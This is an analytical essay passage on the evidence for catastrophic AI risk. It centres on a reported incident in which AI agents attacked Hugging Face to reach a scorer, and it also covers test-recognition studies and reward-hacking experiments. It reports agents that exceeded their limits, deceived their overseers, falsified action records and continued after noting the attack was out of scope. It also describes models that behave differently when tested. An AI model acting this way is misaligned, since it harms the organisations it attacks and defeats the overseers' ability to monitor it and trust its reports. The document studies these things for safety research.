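Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's cases, which involved three organisations, arose from misconfigured evaluations.

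METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 earlier cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. It excludes tests designed to elicit misbehaviour, so the objection that the behaviour was contrived is weaker. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its limits and acted deceptively. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence.

OpenAI also found signs of the same behaviour in ordinary training. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. As in MacDiarmid's experiment, the training rewarded some of the cheating, but this time unintentionally.

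### What the agents were after

Investigators could read the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked. METR had AI systems classify the motives that 100 agents expressed when they joined the attack, and an agent could have several. The scorer interested 97 of the agents, 89 expressed interest in task solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials more generally. The automated scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

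The agents became interested in the scorer because they wrongly believed it would check whether they had obtained the hidden data in the intended way. They had already worked out the data, and OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

The table gives a fingerprint for each of four explanations of the attack.

| Explanation | Its fingerprint | What investigators found |
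| --- | --- | --- |
| Pursuit of a score | Trouble concentrates on tasks that agents can't pass honestly, and their effort follows what they believe the scorer checks | 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved |
| Confusion about scope | Agents reason that the target is permitted, and clearer instructions stop them | Agents often wrote that the attack was out of scope and continued |
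| Misconfiguration | Other capable models do the same in the same faulty set-up, and repairing it ends the behaviour | Some tasks were impossible and the usual safeguards were off |
| A habit learned in training | Similar behaviour appears earlier in training, and removing the episodes that taught it removes the behaviour | Similar behaviour did appear earlier, but METR's investigation did not cover how it arose |

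The evidence is strongest that the agents were pursuing a score. Unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test, so the figure of 93% means that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. But some agents ended their runs early to gather information for the rest, although this meant that they would almost certainly fail. Agents that cared only about their own scores would not be expected to do this.

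Confusion about scope explains less. METR found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. One agent noted that the exploit was outside the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent showed some confusion about authority, dropping its objections when a message on the board told it to go ahead. Confusion could matter more in other incidents. If a faulty set-up connects a model to a real company that it believes is simulated, its attack on that company reveals little about its motives.

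Misconfiguration explains how the agents got the opportunity better than it explains why they took it. OpenAI later found that using its production software and instructions could reduce a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure in this test more than 100-fold. The setting therefore matters a great deal, but the comparison changed several conditions at once, so it is unclear which one mattered. OpenAI's post doesn't name the model in that comparison, and the company told METR that it had withdrawn the main model from research. In the same setting, some agents declined to take part, though over 90% of those already active on the board joined in.

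METR has proposed tests that could do better. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to rerun the models in similar situations, search the training data for earlier examples, and retrain without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR's own investigators could not query the main model, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose.

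The incident also tests the cheating experiment's result outside the experiment. MacDiarmid's result suggests that a model rewarded for cheating might become deceptive and hostile more generally. The agents did deceive, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained small trials in which the record showed a different action from the one the agent took. But the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer and hardly ever about fooling people. One agent vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it considered that social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). This looks more like a cheating habit carried into a new setting than a general turn towards malice. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, so the comparison is incomplete.

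Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover that starts with control of the AI company itself. A commenter suggested a simpler interpretation, in which the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found deception useful. The agents' behaviour in July is about equally likely under both interpretations, so the transcripts are weak evidence for choosing between them. The two interpretations differ more in what they predict about later, more capable agents.

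### Does the evidence converge?

Four lines of evidence bear on AI risk:

- theory, which holds that a capable system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to gain resources and avoid interference;
- experiments on model organisms;
- incidents;
- the judgement of experts.

All four support the claim that AI models can knowingly break limits in pursuit of a task, but only theory and expert judgement bear directly on whether this will lead to a catastrophe. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Their search dates from September 2024, before the experiments and incidents described here, and it excluded the blogs and books where much of the debate takes place. Their criticism therefore applies best to the academic theory.

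Even on the more modest claim, the lines of evidence could share a fault, possibly because they come from so few laboratories. Of METR's 44 incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's published reports on its models, 18 from METR's own tests, three from an OpenAI post and two from companies that stayed anonymous. Anthropic also ran the cheating experiment and the blackmail scenarios. It may account for so many incidents because it publishes more, so the counts can't show whose models behave worst.

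The companies also control what outsiders see. In a note to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR says that participating companies could withdraw silently, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the Hugging Face report. A commenter on LessWrong's post of that report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called for the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have. This control probably hides some incidents, which would make the risk look smaller. METR's selection of cases would make it look larger, because METR chose the most interesting of more than 100 cases of cheating in its own tests.

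A second source is the models' similarity to one another. Developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods, so eight models are not eight independent cases. Researchers also use AI models to judge the results. METR analysed the Hugging Face transcripts largely with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents, and warns that the model's summaries may be too charitable to the agents. Domingues and colleagues reduced this problem by using two judges from different developers.

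Models may also misbehave because their training text contains decades of stories and arguments about rogue AI, and they act out the part when a situation resembles one of those stories. In 2026 Cameron Tice and colleagues trained small language models with different amounts of text about AI. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made the models more misaligned, and adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misalignment from 45% to 9%. A break-in by a model does the same damage whether or not a story inspired it, but the behavior of a model trained on a theory about rogue AI is poor evidence that the theory would hold for a system that wasn't.

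Researchers may also find what they expect, though the record here is fairly reassuring. The experts surveyed before publication did not expect emergent misalignment. Cotra had assumed that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal answers, but she changed her mind after reading the transcripts. Still, people who look for misbehaviour will report finding it more often than not finding it, and nobody has a full count of the experiments that found nothing.

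Expert judgement is the least independent line of evidence, because the experts have read about the other three. Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence observes that each new model brings new researchers who take catastrophic risks seriously. If the models' behaviour persuaded them, adding their opinions to the incidents would count the same evidence twice.

The two most nearly independent pieces of evidence are probably the university experiments on open-weight models and the incident at OpenAI. They involved different institutions, models and training methods, and the ETH Zürich team did not need OpenAI's cooperation. However, the models share much of their training text, and both pieces of evidence rely on AI judges. For the narrower question of what happened in July, OpenAI's transcripts and Hugging Face's forensic analysis are a better pair, because each company recorded the attack. The Decoder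 reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, though Hugging Face's evidence can't show what the agents were trying to achieve.

The theory predates the incidents but may have influenced them. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would try to acquire resources, long before anyone could have based the argument on an agent's behaviour. The 66 agents interested in infrastructure or credentials appear to confirm his prediction, but arguments like his were probably in their training text. Researchers could test how much those arguments affected the agents by training a large model on text without them and giving it similar impossible tasks.

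## Where the comparison with AI risk holds and where it fails

Geologists don't need that kind of control, because what people write about rocks doesn't change the rocks. This is one of several differences between claims about AI and claims about the climate or asteroids, and each one weakens some of the methods that work elsewhere.

### Physical laws and fitted trends

A climate model has to conserve energy. If greenhouse gases reduce the heat a planet loses to space while sunlight stays the same, the planet must warm until the two balance again. This holds even at carbon dioxide levels nobody has yet measured, so modellers have some reason to trust their models beyond the data.

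METR's doubling time has no such law behind it, and neither do scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors shrink as developers add computing power and data. Sarma and colleagues report that scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude, but forecasters still disagree about whether continuing them would lead to general intelligence. Some forecasters have looked for a firmer basis by assuming that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain, but estimates of the brain's computation also span orders of magnitude. The lack of a law weakens extrapolation most, because two curves that fit the same past data can diverge later, as Lenski's did.

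Climate models, like AI forecasts, contain fitted parts. The cloud formulas in the Hamburg model were so uncertain that a few corrections doubled the model's climate sensitivity. Some AI trends also have physical constraints, since chip factories and data centres take years to build. But errors about clouds still have to fit within a fixed energy budget, and nobody knows of a comparable limit on errors about AI.

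*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an undergraduate essay, concludes that climate warnings deserve more credence than AI warnings. It argues that climate scientists have made testable predictions that came true and can point to a known causal relation, whereas AI researchers have a history of overpromising. One example is Japan's Fifth Generation project, which cost $850 million and ended in disappointment in 1992.

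Greenhouse theory, however, came before any measured greenhouse warming. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 5 or 6°C. Anyone who insisted on a record of successful predictions would have dismissed him, but he was right about the warming, though his figure was nearly twice today's best estimate. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who note that in early research on warming and the ozone hole, scientists predicted damage before they detected it, and looked for it because they had predicted it.

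This reply answers the demand for a track record but not the point about causes. Arrhenius could start from measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs heat. Omohundro's argument that AI systems will seek resources includes no measured quantity from which to calculate how often they will do so or how far they will go. Climate warnings therefore deserve more credence, especially about the size of the effect. But priority also depends on how bad each outcome would be and what people can do about it, so the essay's conclusion that climate change should have a higher priority doesn't follow.

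### A subject that keeps changing

Carbon dioxide absorbs the same wavelengths today as it did in 1896, but AI developers replace their models every few months, and a finding about one model may not hold for the next. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), gives an example. Earlier models had cheated about as often whether or not the prompt told them that they were in a test. Four days after peralice wrote about this, a new model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, behaved differently. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line had only cut the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the comparison covers one staged environment, so peralice calls it very tentative.

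Changes like this weaken small-scale experiments and fingerprints, which assume that a cause observed in one model will produce the same pattern in the next. Researchers can run the same test on every generation and treat the trend as the finding. They could also publish a prediction about the next model before its release, as seismologists do for the next five years of earthquakes.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that a test environment realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Over a long series of tests, an apparent change in behaviour could therefore come from a change in how convincing the test was, much as the apparent rise in winter cold extremes came from changes in where people took measurements.

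### Forecasts that affect the outcome

Forecasts of AI can affect how AI develops, whereas Hansen's forecast of the cooling after Pinatubo had no effect on the haze. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. Their example of a forecast that helped to fulfil itself is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady rate. The semiconductor industry based its plans on it, and Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast of catastrophe may prove wrong because it alarms people into preventing the catastrophe.

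AI forecasts can change what people do, which makes it harder to score them against what happened. Climate scientists have the same difficulty, since governments may cut emissions after reading a projection, so they make each projection conditional on an emissions scenario. Sarma and colleagues recommend something similar for AI, with forecasters saying how they expect capabilities to develop under different levels of investment or different diplomatic choices.

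Conditioning forecasts on what people actually did works less well for AI than for climate. Hausfather's team could separate bad physics from bad emissions assumptions because every influence on the climate can be converted into watts per square metre. Nobody has a common unit for the effects of a safety law, a new training method and a rivalry between two companies. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of an AI disaster without a certain law and 2% with it, while a sceptic says 1% either way. The government passes the law and no disaster follows. The sceptic gave that outcome a 99% chance and the forecaster gave it 98%, so it barely favours the sceptic, and it leaves the 20% forecast untested. Forecasts of smaller incidents are easier to test, because researchers can compare companies with different safeguards in the same year.

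### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a star, a language model may behave differently when it is being observed, because made-up data or an oddly convenient temptation can reveal that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models recognize tests. It collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it came from an evaluation. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest scored highest.

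Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, since a model that can answer the question when asked may never raise it unprompted. Some models do raise it. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic figures in which verbal signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during its training in 2025.

How much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less clear. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews the experiments. In one, researchers strengthened or weakened a model's internal signs of test awareness, and the size and direction of the change in behaviour varied from model to model. In another, inserting or deleting written remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

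Anthropic's audit suggests that the effect of test awareness is growing. Its investigators read the internal activations of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 43% of audit transcripts, signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

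In a study published in November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, whereas the usual fear is that models behave better in tests. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of the test cases, against 5% to 23% in real use. Their guess about the test's purpose seemed to matter most. They respected the warnings in 61% of the attempts where they guessed correctly, but in only 23% of those where they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen matched the test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

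Test awareness can therefore distort results in either direction, but the case that matters most for catastrophic risk is a dangerous model that passes. Suppose a safe model passes a test 95% of the time. A dangerous one passes 10% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test and 95% if it does. Without recognition, a pass favours the safe hypothesis by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5 to one. If the dangerous model recognises 80% of tests, its chance of passing is

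$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.78$$

and the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.2. Ten passes would then be worth less than one pass on a test that the model couldn't recognise, and only if the model's chances of recognising each test were independent. If every test in the series had the same giveaway, further passes would add hardly anything.

Disguising tests better can only partly stop models from recognising them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do, so a model given such a task has good reason to suspect a test. Anthropic has acknowledged that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. *A Calibrated Instrument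 for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. That was reasonable, because the likelihood ratio was near 1, meaning that an aligned model and a misaligned one were about equally likely to produce the results.

The best reply is to observe models in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Real use shows how models handle everyday warnings, but it includes few situations where a mistake would be catastrophic.

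### No earlier catastrophe to count

Geologists estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact from craters and from counts of smaller asteroids. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI have no sound basis. Forecasters have no similar past events to count and no trusted theory of the kind that partly supports the asteroid estimates. They have to rely on personal judgement, which varies enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more and another quarter at 0.25% or less.

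A good record on other questions can't show whose judgement to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure of telling them apart with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with the Brier score. A fairer comparison would give both the same questions. Luck would then mostly cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. The argument still holds, because no tournament asks nearly that many.

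They conclude that governments shouldn't base costly restrictions on such numbers, because a state has to justify its restrictions to people who reasonably disagree. But a government that does nothing is also acting on a judgement that the risk is too small to justify the cost. The lack of evidence undermines a confident estimate of 0.01% as much as a confident estimate of 10%. Governments can also prepare for scenarios without agreeing on how probable they are, as Sarma and colleagues recommend and defence planners already do.

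The lack of any precedent for an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, is only weak evidence of safety. El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that people should become more sceptical because nobody has observed one in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good described the idea. But Good's argument was about machines that surpass people at designing machines. For most of those sixty years nobody was close to building one, so the absence of an explosion was about equally probable whether Good was right or wrong. El Louadi's better evidence is that progress has followed smooth curves with no sign of a threshold, which counts somewhat against a sudden explosion. His claim that no system had shown autonomous strategic awareness became harder to defend within a year, after hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

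A short record without failures is also weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. If the chance of disaster had been one in ten per flight, nine safe flights in a row would still have happened 39% of the time. Extinction poses a further problem, known as the anthropic shadow, because nobody would be left to record it.

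Smaller events could partly fill the missing record, just as small asteroid impacts help to estimate how often large ones happen. METR's list of incidents is a start, but nobody knows how many agent runs it was drawn from. It is also unclear whether a takeover would be a larger version of a cheating incident, the way a large asteroid is a larger version of a small one.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

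Someone may still produce a careful argument that the risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such a result needs correcting. A report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion gives the chance if its argument is sound. Let $X$ be the disaster and $A$ the statement that the argument is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(X|A)\,P(A) + P(X|\neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

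Suppose the report's argument has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the disaster would have a one in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument were flawed. The risk from a flawed argument is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure, so nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

A flaw rate of one in 1,000 is probably too low, because Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Experts also make mistakes when lives are at stake. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out reactions involving one form of lithium. In 2005 the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case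 for a particle collider that had already been running for five years. The case relied on the Earth having survived so far, but any observer would find that their planet had survived, however dangerous such collisions were. The corrected estimate of the risk was still very low.

One objection is that uncertainty could just as well lower the probability. Ord and colleagues answer that when an estimate is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. Likewise, when an estimate is close to 100%, almost any alternative is lower, so the formula also counts against people who are nearly certain of doom. The table applies the formula to three arguments about AI, assuming that each has a 10% chance of being flawed and that the risk would be 1% if it were.

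| Probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound | Probability after allowing for a flaw |
| --- | --- |
| One in a million | About one in 1,000 |
| 3% | 2.8% |
| 95% | 86% |

The correction greatly changes the result of the reassuring argument but hardly affects the middle one. But it depends on the 1%, and Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can justify numbers of that kind. They add that no model can estimate the probability that it is itself wrong. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a very small figure is unsupported than for finding the right one.

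Independent arguments reduce the problem. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes it made would evaporate. If they didn't evaporate, they also couldn't shed their electric charge, which would leave them harmless. If both arguments failed, similar black holes made by cosmic rays should already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The collider would be dangerous only if all three arguments failed. A developer who wants to show that an AI model is safe would need similarly independent arguments. If the model can recognise a set of behavioural tests, the whole set counts as only one argument.

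### Whether to wait for evidence

Climate scientists had decades to compare early projections with later observations, but AI researchers may not have that long. Sarma and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research inside a company, so that capabilities advance faster than outsiders can observe them. In that scenario, any method that relies on later outcomes would produce its result too late to act on.

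Casper and colleagues argue that demanding strong evidence before acting makes this worse, because it can delay the rules that would produce the evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they work. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, for example, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that limited understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but regard it as a reason to adopt process rules now. Their proposals include registration of large models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. Of the seven jurisdictions they examined in February 2025, only the European Union had enacted an incident-reporting requirement, though Brazil had proposed one.

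The main objections are that paperwork is a burden and leads to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised many of these steps, and that lawmakers would adopt stricter rules only if the information persuaded them. Their historical argument is weaker because it compares calls for more evidence on AI with the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, where the warnings turned out to be true. A fair comparison would also include false alarms.

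People who ask for strong evidence may disagree with Casper and colleagues less than it seems. The seventeen researchers whom Casper and colleagues criticise most asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies, which would leave room for incident reports. The real dispute is over costly restrictions, and it depends on how likely a disaster is and how likely a warning is to come in time. Suppose a restriction costs 1 unit and prevents a disaster that would cost 100. If the chance of disaster is 5%, waiting for a warning before imposing the restriction is cheaper on average only if the warning has more than about an 81% chance of coming in time. If the chance of disaster is 0.5%, waiting is cheaper on average even with no warning. Both sides can be reasoning correctly from different probabilities, and neither has the evidence to show that the other's are wrong.

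Governments can shorten the delay by agreeing in advance what would count as a warning. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should drop their slower scenarios if AI systems automate more than half of AI research or complete software projects of several weeks by themselves.

### An advantage that other sciences lack

AI researchers can copy the actual system they study, which no climate scientist or geologist can do. They can start a thousand runs of the same model from the same point and change one sentence in half of them, as peralice did. They can also store a model and test it again years later, if its developer keeps it available. Climate modellers can do these things only with a simulated Earth.

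Researchers can also look inside a model, which partly addresses the problem of models recognising tests. In 2025 Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activations during a test, which made it behave as it did with real users. They could check that the method worked because they had trained the model to behave differently in the first place. Nobody can make that check on an ordinary model, whose behaviour in a real emergency is unknown. Li and colleagues add that outsiders can't use such methods on the leading closed models, because only the companies have access to the internals. Even a complete account of one model might not hold for its successor.

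The table lists the methods of the older sciences and what each would need to work for claims about catastrophic risk from AI.

| Method | What it would need in AI | Whether that exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts scored later | Dated forecasts of serious harm, conditional on policy and investment | For test scores, yes. For catastrophe, almost none, and no settled ones |
| Hindcasts | Past cases that the forecaster neither fitted nor already knew | Partly, for trends in capability. Not for catastrophes |
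| Fingerprints | Different predictions from each possible cause, and experiments that can separate them | In early form, for misbehaviour in small experiments |
| Physical traces | Full transcripts and training data, open to outside investigators | Partly. Companies hold the records and can redact them |
| Rates from smaller events | A full count of incidents, and a known relation between small and large ones | Incomplete lists of incidents. No known relation |
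| Independent lines of evidence | Laboratories, models and judges that don't share the same faults | Few, and they overlap |
| Small-scale experiments | Proof that results hold in real use and in later models | Many experiments. Comparisons with real use have only begun |
| Extrapolation from known laws | A law that limits how capabilities or behaviour can change | No |
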